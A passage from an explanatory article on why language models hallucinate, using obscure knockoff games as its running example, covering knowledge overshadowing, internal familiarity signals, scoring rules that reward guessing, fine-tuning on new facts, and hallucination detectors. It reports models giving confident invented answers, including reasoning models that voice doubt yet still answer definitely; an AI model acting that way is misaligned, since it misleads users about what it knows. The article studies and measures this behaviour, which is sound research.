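To find the pairs, Hu and colleagues collected structured profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names and used a program to find profiles with similar meanings. Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both scientists in a pair and added a fact that ruled out one of them. For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who delivered the Gibbs Lectureship, was a foreign member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model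 has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and only the last fact rules out Einstein.

In separate conversations, the team also asked whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. If the model answers both questions correctly but still chooses Einstein, it had the knowledge and failed to use it. The table shows the percentage of wrong choices. "Low" and "high" refer to how much the model reasons before answering, which is also how the two DeepSeek versions differ.

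| Model | All questions | Both facts known | One or both facts not known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9 | 19.0 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2 | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2 | 34.5 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6 | 6.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.1 | 2.6 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8 | 7.9 | 34.5 |
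| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3 | 6.2 | 37.2 |

Every model did better when it had answered both separate questions correctly, but none became fully reliable. Claude with low reasoning made 699 errors, and in 424 of those cases it had answered both questions correctly. Gemini's results should not count in a ranking, because Gemini wrote the questions.

Lucky guesses on the separate questions cannot explain many of these errors. If a model answers that one scientist won the prize and the other did not, it is either right about both or wrong about both, and pure guessing would produce these outcomes equally often. Claude with low reasoning was right about both in 2,233 cases and wrong about both in 25. Guessing therefore accounts for roughly 25 of the correct pairs, far too few to explain 424 errors.

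When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the question, six of the eight model versions made no errors, and the worst, DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, got 3.4% wrong. The deciding fact was worded as before, so the models could understand a phrase like "never received". Their difficulty was recalling the fact from their weights when they needed it. This would also explain why reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek so much, since a model that works through the problem in writing can recall each scientist's prizes before it chooses. But more reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini.

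The models also tended to fail on the same questions. All eight versions missed the same ten, which would be almost impossible if their errors were unrelated. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that different models learn the same misleading associations. The answer key could also be wrong for some of the ten, although the team checked the questions before using them.

### Fame or association?

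Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by the length, views and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61.3% of questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. Claude with low reasoning, for instance, got 17.4% of them wrong, compared with 34.2% of the rest. So the models were not simply choosing the more famous scientist, as a model might choose the more famous studio. They probably did better on these questions because they know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily.

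Hu and colleagues conclude that models are misled by specific associations, such as between a scientist and a prize or institution, and not by fame in general. They did not measure these associations, because the training text of all the models is private. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) offers some independent support. It found that a model's accuracy was more strongly related to how often the subject of a question and its answer occurred together than to the popularity of either. It also describes both kinds of error: a model that does not know who directed a film may name a better-known director, or someone often mentioned alongside the film.

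Fame would lead a model to name a giant such as Nintendo for many obscure games, while association would lead it to name studio A for G, even if A is a small company with one hit. The TrapQA results favour association, but its questions gave the model two names to choose from. Someone who asks who made G supplies no names, which gives the model more opportunity to name a famous studio.

### How strong are the assumptions?

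Hu and colleagues also present a theory of why such errors happen. In their account, a question activates several paths to an answer. One path leads to the correct answer y*, and another, the shortcut, leads to the wrong answer y′. Their main theorem says that

P(y′)/P(y*) ≳ (π′/π*) × (c′/c*)

where π′ and π* are the frequencies of the two paths in the training text, and c′ and c* are the probabilities that each path produces its answer. If the shortcut is more frequent and at least as certain, the wrong answer wins.

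The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. One of them, that the wording of the question does not change the relative odds of the two candidates, is very close to the definition of overshadowing. The theorem therefore describes what happens once a model ignores the deciding fact, but not why the model ignores it. If the assumption always held, a model would fail every question that had a more frequent shortcut, but the models answered most of the questions correctly, and nearly all of them when they had the profiles.

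A weaker but more realistic version in the paper's appendix lets the question multiply or divide the weight of each path by up to a factor B. The shortcut is certain to outweigh the correct path only if it is more than B² times as frequent. If F is mentioned 100 times as often as G, studio A is certain to win when B is below 10. If G's title can shift the weights by more than that, the correct answer may win. Nobody has measured B for any model, so this version can't predict an error rate, but it does show what a model would need to resist lopsided training text.

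### From dates and scientists to games

Questions about who made a game share some features with both sets of experiments. A model has to remember each game's maker separately, as it does the invented dates, and a copy resembles its original at least as closely as the scientists in TrapQA resemble each other. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about athletes, 500 about musicians and 500 about buildings. GPT-5.2 got 7.2%, 9.6% and 17.4% of them wrong, respectively, so the difficulty is not limited to questions about scientists.

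However, the main TrapQA questions give a description and ask for a name, whereas "Who made G?" gives a name and asks for a fact. "Who made G?" is therefore more like the separate questions about Einstein's and Witten's prizes, which most of the models usually answered correctly. A closer equivalent to the main questions would describe a 2014 puzzle game in which the player slides and merges numbered tiles, add that its makers did not release it for free, and ask whether it is *Threes* or *2048*. A model could know that *2048* was free and still choose it. The TrapQA results are most relevant to questions like this, which people do ask when they half remember a game.

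Real pages about knockoffs also differ from the training data in the overshadowing experiments, where each statement contained one answer. A page about G often says that G copies F, and may name both studio A and studio B. Suppose five pages mention G, all five name studio B, and four also name studio A. Even a model that uses G's full title will then have learned a strong link between G and studio A. Such pages could make the wrong answer more likely without any overshadowing.

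Mentioning the original game on a knockoff's page could make a model more likely to name the wrong maker, but it could also make this less likely. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model is better at telling two things apart if its training text has discussed them together, because it can learn how they differ. A review containing the phrase "studio B's copy of studio A's hit", for example, distinguishes the two makers. Nobody has yet tested which effect is stronger. One test would be to ask models who made real knockoffs whose makers are known, and compare how often they name the original's maker when the knockoff's page mentions the original and when it doesn't.

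## What decides whether a model answers or says that it does not know?

A model that has learned very little about the obscure game G can say that it doesn't know who made the game, rather than name studio A or any other studio. Whether it does depends partly on internal signals that track how familiar a name is, and partly on which replies training rewarded.

### Signals for known and unknown names

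In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. These labels are rough, because a model can correctly guess a fact about something it has hardly read about.

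A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each list. Ferrando and colleagues analysed the lists with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a list as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a very large set. Researchers call these patterns directions, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

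For each of the four types of entity, the team scored a direction by taking the percentage of known names on which it was active and subtracting the percentage of unknown names on which it was active. A direction active on 90% of known films and 5% of unknown ones would score 85 points for films. The team then picked the directions with the highest minimum score across the four types, which ruled out directions that worked only for films.

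The best directions were in the middle layers, around the ninth. The "known" direction was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" direction was also active more often, and the "known" one less often, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

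To test whether these directions affect the reply, the team changed their strength while the chat version of the model processed 100 questions about unknown entities. If x is the list of numbers for a token and d is a direction, they replaced x with x + αd, where α sets the strength of the change. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smallest model decline almost every question, and removing that direction from its weights made it decline far fewer than usual. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to hallucinate an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, that the unaltered model had declined to answer.

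The changes were very large, about twice the size of the lists the team added them to, and they had weaker effects in two larger models. But the team compared them with ten randomly chosen directions, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance to the model.

The team found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the same directions also changed refusals in the chat model. Pretraining seems to produce the distinction between known and unknown names, and post-training to link it to declining. The "unknown" direction also interferes with recall. Parts of the model called attention heads copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" direction made them attend less to known names too. A false "unknown" signal for G could therefore keep the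 model from using what it learned from the few pages about that game in its training data.

Asking the model directly is not a good substitute for reading these signals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the small Gemma model whether it was sure it knew a player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for ones it did not know.

### Declining by default

Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced the process in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). Its researchers worked out which features influenced one another as Claude 3.5 Haiku produced an answer. Features are patterns much like Ferrando and colleagues' directions.

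One of their questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the model only had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

The model declines to answer by default, and a familiar name switches this default off. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about. Batkin's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. The word "sport" also activates features that favour naming a sport, but these have less influence on the reply. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

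The researchers checked this by changing the features. When they activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Jordan. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline.

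The error about Karpathy also comes from a misapplied pattern, since the paper belongs to his field. A model could make the same kind of error when asked for an early, forgotten game by a famous studio. The studio's name would switch off the model's default of saying that it does not know, and the model would name a well-known game of the right type.

Anthropic's researchers studied only a few questions in one model, and some results did not fit their explanation. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer a question about Jordan. Most of the other changes had to be very strong to have an effect. The researchers conclude that they identified only part of the mechanism.

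### Is a knockoff's title familiar?

G's title shares a word with the title of the famous game F. If that word activates some of the features that F's full title activates, it could suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model would name a maker. Knowledge overshadowing would then make the model more likely to name studio A. This account is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested the titles of knockoff games.

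"20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" are evidence against it. Both are made from familiar titles, as a knockoff's title is, but both activated the "unknown" direction. However, they are two examples from a small model, and their originals are so famous that the model may have learned the exact wording. It may not have learned the title of a moderately successful puzzle game as precisely.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested newer models with the names of people. The models reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the public figures they resembled. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also responded as if they recognised a particular person in 14% to 20% of cases where the name was made up. Matching a misspelling to the right person is usually helpful, because people make typing errors. But makers of knockoffs deliberately choose titles close to a famous one, so a model that treats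 such a title as a misspelling will describe the original game and name that game's maker.

### A signal that does not control the reply

A model can also detect that a name is unfamiliar and still invent an answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model with 50 questions about fake things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier could separate the two groups perfectly using the model's internal numbers.

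But when Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times, the model did not decline any more often. This seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues, whose "unknown" direction made the same model refuse almost every time. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that Galeone and colleagues made their change too late in the model. Their feature came from layer 22, so changing it could not affect the attention heads that Ferrando and colleagues studied most closely, which are in layers 18 and 20.

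Galeone and colleagues had more success with directions based on the model's vocabulary. They built one by taking words that often open a cautious reply, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracting words that open a confident one, such as "The". Adding this direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real things.

They built another direction from words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot". The two directions were nearly at right angles, about 83° apart, so strengthening the first barely strengthened the second. Turning the first by 15° towards the second worked better. On questions about plausible but made-up things, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, the refusal rate rose from 13% to 60%, while the model wrongly declined about 2% of questions about real things.

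The perfect separation of real from fake may not carry over to knockoffs, because many knockoff titles, unlike "Norlandia", do not sound invented. Invented names are also unusual strings of letters, which could affect a model's internal numbers even if the model has no signal for familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing well-known and little-known real names in a family of Polish models. The internal measurements still separated the two groups almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00. Galeone and colleagues found a similar result for common and obscure real names in Gemma.

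These comparisons show that the signal tracks familiarity. A real but forgotten knockoff and one that nobody made could therefore both register as unfamiliar. A model that declined to answer whenever the signal was strong would invent fewer games, but it would also withhold correct answers about obscure real ones.

### Why guessing pays

Developers can train a model to decline more often, but whether they have reason to depends on how they measure success. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a 40% chance of naming G's maker correctly, a guess scores 0.4 points on average and declining scores 0. Guessing scores higher on average even when the chance is only 1%, so on such a test a model that never admits uncertainty will beat an otherwise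 identical one that does.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. Nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

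As a remedy, they propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above 0 only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the paper misprints it as 2), and a guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average. The model should therefore decline.

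The American SAT once deducted marks for wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exams still do, or did until recently. Researchers have also used such penalties in specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a confidence target in their instructions, since a few extra tests will have little influence if all the prominent ones still reward guessing. Stating the target also allows models to be compared fairly, because the best balance between answering and declining depends on the penalty for an error.

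Results from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of expert knowledge, show how much this matters. The table's last two columns apply different penalties to the approximate shares of right and wrong answers that two models gave in October 2026.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence above which guessing pays | Average score of a 40% guess | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
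| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 2 | 44 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −130 | 14 |

Fable scores higher than Carbon when errors carry no penalty, but lower under all three penalties. Both models had the same instruction to answer only if confident, so the rows for penalties of 3 and 9 may be unfair to Fable, which might have declined more often if the instructions had stated a higher penalty.

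### Do penalties make models decline?

AA-Omniscience itself subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it has a penalty of 1 and a confidence target of 50%. SimpleQA Verified, the 2025 set of 1,000 short factual questions, discourages guessing much less. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, its F-score is 2C/(A + N). One more guess raises this score on average if its chance of being right is above C/(A + N), which is half the current F-score. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3%, so any guess with more than about a 14% chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

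The best AA-Omniscience scores have risen since November 2025, but a model can improve its score by learning more facts, so the rise does not show that the penalty taught models to decline. The clearest test would be to train two copies of a model identically except for the penalty, then compare how often they answer wrongly and how often they decline questions they could have answered.

Training can improve a model's judgement of what it can answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven open models to predict whether their own answers would be correct. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly, and calculated a score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". To measure the effect of training, they used the probability that this score is higher for a question the model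 answers correctly than for one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This measure rose in all seven models, for example from 0.724 to 0.812 in the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. But the smallest model's share of correct answers fell from 20% to 6%, which left it of little use even though it had become better at predicting its failures.

These models learned from labels that marked their answers as right or wrong. Fu and colleagues also developed a method with explicit rewards and penalties. The model writes out some reasoning, judges whether it can answer, then gives an answer or explains why it can't. It loses points for a wrong answer and for declining a question it could have answered. The penalties for wrong answers are larger than the reward for a good explanation. This is the last of three training stages, which the team reports together improve the model's judgement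 of newly learned facts.

### What happens when a model learns new facts

A developer might try to prevent errors about obscure games by training a finished model on a list of those games, but this could make the model invent more about other things. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fine-tuning PaLM 2, a base model from Google. They trained it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case questions and answers about places, people, authors and similar subjects.

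The researchers first tested which of these facts the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of example questions and collected 17 answers for each set. If all 170 answers were wrong, they counted the fact as unknown. They then made training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned more of the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

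accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Suppose half of the set is unknown. If the model has learned only the known half, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6%. If it has learned everything, the prediction is 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when the training set contained only unknown facts. After a few passes through that set, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions it had consistently got right before. After 50 passes, it correctly answered only 55.8% of them. So training on new facts made the model worse at using what it had already learned.

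Stopping training early avoids most of this damage, but mainly because the model has not yet learned the new facts. A shop that wants its chatbot to remember a catalogue of obscure games would therefore gain little from stopping early, and would do better to supply the catalogue as a document with each question.

Learning new facts can also make a model worse at judging what it can answer. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at predicting which answers would be correct. The 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 dropped most, from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Training the models afterwards to judge their own answers more than reversed the decline in every case and preserved most of the gain in accuracy. A developer who adds facts to a model may therefore also need to retrain it to judge its answers.

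*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* discusses a finding that suggests how the damage arises. In 2025, Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that learns that studio B made G may start to name studio B for other games. The model is again overgeneralising, but from a single recent example instead of many similar ones.

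Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its reply imitates the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers always named a studio, fine-tuning has in effect trained the model to name studios for unfamiliar games. By the same logic, fine-tuning on examples that answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" should make the model more likely to decline.

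### Does reasoning help or hurt?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models are less likely to notice that they lack information when they reason before answering. The test contains over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, others have no known answer, and many leave out necessary information. In one question of the last kind, a dog's owner wants to know how much of a drug to give it, and mentions that the prescription is per kilogram but not what the dog weighs.

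Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which reasoning training concentrates, and often made up information missing from the question. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often on unanswerable ones, and less often on some sets of questions.

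The developers of Tülu 3, an open family of models, released copies from successive stages of post-training, and comparing them helps to identify the stage responsible. Training on good responses and on people's preferences mostly made the model better at abstaining, except where the question left out information. The next stage rewarded answers that a program could check, and abstention got worse. Kalai and colleagues criticise this kind of grading, and here it was used as a training reward, so the result supports their argument more directly than their survey of benchmarks does. However, the result comes from only one family of models, whose developers were not trying to teach abstention at that stage.

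The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in reasoning models whose internal states indicate that a problem has no solution, but which try to solve it anyway. Like the small Gemma model, they seem to have a usable signal that has too little influence on the reply.

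Other results are more favourable to reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek tell similar scientists apart, but the models had often learned the facts they needed. A model has no facts to recall about an invented game, so longer reasoning could just as well produce more invented details.

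Fu and colleagues tested how reasoning affects the judgement itself. They gave Qwen2.5-7B increasing amounts of its own solution to a mathematics problem and asked each time whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution got longer, J moved closer to 0 or 1. This shows that reasoning made the judgement firmer, but it doesn't show whether the judgement became more accurate, because they compared J with the model's own final "yes" or "no" rather than with whether the solution was right.

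Most questions in AbstentionBench are not about obscure entities. Its false-premise questions are the most similar to asking who made a game that doesn't exist. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, left many AA-Omniscience questions unanswered.

Instructions also helped the older models. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing when a model should not give a definite answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little increase in unnecessary refusals. The prompt requires no retraining, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. Someone asking about an obscure game can try adding that the game may not exist and that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

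## Can an invented fact be detected from the model's own behaviour?

When a model says that studio A made the obscure game G, a user can look for signs that the answer is invented by asking again, asking about a related detail, or changing the question to see whether the answer changes. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activations while it answers. These tests don't check the answer against the facts, so they work only if wrong answers differ from right ones in the model's behaviour or activations.

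### Asking the same question ten times

A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, but its guesses usually vary from one answer to the next. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, uses this difference to check long answers. It prompts the model for the same text several more times and measures how well the new versions support each sentence of the original. If the first description of a game dates it to 1994 and the others give 1991, 1996 and 1997, the sentence with the date scores badly. The method needs only the text of the replies, so it works with any chatbot.

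Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in the same year, measures how widely a model's answers differ in meaning. Suppose a model answers "Who made G?" ten times, and five answers name studio A, three name studio B and two name studio C, in various wordings.

The first step is to group the answers by meaning. A program puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. "Studio A made G" and "G is a studio A game" belong together. "A Japanese studio made G" would need a separate group even if studio A is Japanese, because it doesn't imply that the studio was A. The entropy of the three groups is

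−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, about 2.30, if they all had different meanings. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of "studio A" would also score 2.30, although the model had given the same answer each time. (The full method weights the answers by their probabilities instead of just counting them.)

A tester then picks a threshold and distrusts any answer whose entropy is above it. The entropy doesn't show which answer is right, because a nine-to-one split between A and B gives 0.33 whichever answer has the nine votes.

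Researchers usually score such detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tan, Sun and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia and science questions with four open models in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, but only on errors that changed from one sample to the next.

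Invented facts are harder to detect in long answers, because a single reply can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers scored only about 0.71 in tests by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*.

### Asking who wrote it

A second kind of test is to ask the model for a detail it should be able to recall if the thing is real. Ayush Agrawal and colleagues used this test on references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024). They asked the model several times who wrote a given book or article, as an indirect way of checking whether it exists, and compared the answers. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent authors for invented references, but often named the correct authors for real ones.

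An invented title has no true authors for the model to recall, so the model tends to give different names when asked several times who wrote it. Asking directly whether the title exists has only two likely answers, and a model that leans towards "yes" will give that answer every time. Each question about who wrote the title should go in a separate conversation, because a model that has already named an author will tend to build on that name.

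For games, the equivalent is to ask who made them. This should work for an invented game whose title suggests no particular studio, but it should fail for an invented copy of F, the famous game, because the title may lead the model to name studio A every time. It would be better to ask about something the title doesn't help to predict, such as the release date or the composer. If ten separate conversations produce studio A ten times but eight different release dates, the model probably has no specific information about the game, and "studio A" probably comes from the title.

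Nobody seems to have tested this version on games. A model's training data may include who made a real game but not when it came out. Release dates that vary between answers are therefore a reason to doubt the studio the model names, but they don't show that it is wrong. Consistent dates are better evidence that the training data covered the game, although the model could also be repeating a false page.

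### Reading the model's internal numbers

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names. Obeso and some of the same researchers then built a detector that flags invented names, dates and references as a model writes them.

To train it, they needed long answers with each such item marked as real or invented. They sent models thousands of requests for as many specific details as possible about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and published research. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and reference in the replies and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information.

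These labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. The team also inserted 904 known errors into passages from Wikipedia, and the labelling process caught 80.6% of them but wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged items. The team's decision to count "insufficient information" as a hallucination is more worrying for obscure games. A real knockoff that has left no trace on the web would get the same label as an invented one, so a detector trained on such labels could learn to flag both.

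The simplest detector reads the list of numbers h that represents a token in one of the model's last layers, and calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are weights learned from the labels, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The score for a whole name or date is the highest score of any token in it, because the error may be in only one place. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last two digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model. These can change what the model writes, but the team found that a penalty during training kept the changes small with little loss of accuracy.

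The table shows the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study. The detector was not trained on the medical answers or the mathematics problems.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple detector | Detector with extra weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

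A detector with an AUC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. In long factual answers, the better detector caught 72% of the invented items when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of the real ones. At those rates, if an answer listed 100 games and 20 were invented, the detector would flag about 14 of the invented games and 8 of the real ones. More than a third of its warnings would be false, and it would miss about six invented games.

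Acting on the warnings also suppresses correct answers. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping Llama whenever a token's score was too high and replacing the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, this raised the share of attempted questions that the model got right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of its correct answers. They don't consider the detector reliable enough for real products yet.

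Detectors trained on one model also worked on answers from other models, with an AUC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from their own. People can't normally read the internal numbers of a closed model, but they could feed its answers to an open model that has a detector. The detectors did worse on text from larger models, however, perhaps because a small model hasn't learned all the true facts that a larger one has.

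The detector seems better suited to catching an invented game than a wrong maker. When a model credits a real game to the wrong real studio, only the connection between the two names is false. Obeso and colleagues describe such errors as the main limitation of looking for invented items. The trivia results are more encouraging, since a wrong answer to a trivia question is often the name of a real person or place. But the detector had been trained on similar questions with the wrong answers marked, and nobody has yet trained one this way on games and their makers.

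### Taking out the part that identifies the game

The fourth test checks for knowledge overshadowing by removing the part of the question that distinguishes G from F. If the model ignored that part, its answer should stay much the same.

In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues remove one token of the question at a time and compare the model's probabilities for the next token with and without it. In this invented example, the distinguishing part of G's title is missing from the second question:

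| Answer | Full question | Distinguishing part removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studio A | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Studio B | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Studio C | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

Studio A is the most likely answer in both cases, which is a warning sign. If the model had used the whole title and given studio B a probability of 0.90, removing part of the title would have changed the answer, and there would be no warning.

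Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 82% for predicting hallucinations in this way. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of warnings that are correct and the share of errors caught. The 82% comes from Llama 2 after training on random token sequences, with 100 common statements for each rare one. Scores were 64% to 74% on questions about celebrities, which tested what three models had learned in ordinary pretraining.

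Even those scores may be less impressive than they look. The models hallucinated on 81% to 86% of the celebrity questions. If the detector was tested on the same mix of right and wrong answers, a program that always gave a warning would have had an F1 of 89% to 93%. In their 2025 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy instead of F1. A revised version of the test predicted hallucinations with an accuracy of 18% to 53%, compared with 5% or less for asking the models beforehand whether they were confident.

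A more basic problem is that the test only shows that the model ignored part of the question, and the answer may still be right. Suppose again that studio A made 90 of the 100 games that share a title word with F, and that the model names studio A for all of them without using the rest of the title. Removing the rest never changes the answer, so the test gives 100 warnings, and 90 of them are false alarms. The test is more useful for a game that someone already suspects of being a knockoff.

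People without access to the probabilities can try a rough version of this test by replacing the distinguishing words in G's title with invented ones. If a chatbot names studio A as the maker of both G and several made-up titles that contain the shared word, its answer about G is probably a guess from that word.

### Correcting the answer while the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues also use the comparison to change the answer, which is called contrastive decoding. They score each possible token by taking the logarithm of its probability with the distinguishing part and subtracting the logarithm of its probability without it. This ranks the tokens by the ratio of the two probabilities. In the example above, studio A has a ratio of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and studio B has 0.30/0.02 = 15, so the program picks studio B.

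Studio C would have the highest ratio, 100, if the comparison included every token, even though the model gives it a very low probability. The 2025 version therefore includes only tokens with at least 1% of the most likely token's probability. Here that minimum is 0.006, which excludes studio C.

In the 2024 paper, this reduced hallucination rates by 11.2% to 39.4% in relative terms. The largest reduction was on made-up events with invented dates, where Phi-2's rate fell from 23.1% to 14.0%. The smallest was on the celebrity questions, where the rate for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 fell from 86.1% to 76.4%. Repeating the rare condition in the question, giving the model more instructions or asking it to reason step by step made little difference on the celebrity questions, and sometimes increased the errors.

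The 2025 version, CoDA, improved the share of correct answers more clearly:

| Task | Model | Usual method | CoDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete a sequence of random tokens learned in training | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| Answer from a document in which a name has been changed | Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| End a well-known proverb with an unusual word | Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 41.9% |

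These are large gains, but the models still failed at least half the time. On ordinary trivia and general-knowledge tests, CoDA raised or lowered Llama 2's accuracy by about two percentage points or less. In the second and third tasks, the question or document supplies the unusual information, so the model doesn't have to recall it, but a question about G supplies only the title. If the training text never mentioned G's maker, contrastive decoding may reduce the probability of studio A, but the studio that replaces it will be another guess.

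### When every answer is the same and wrong

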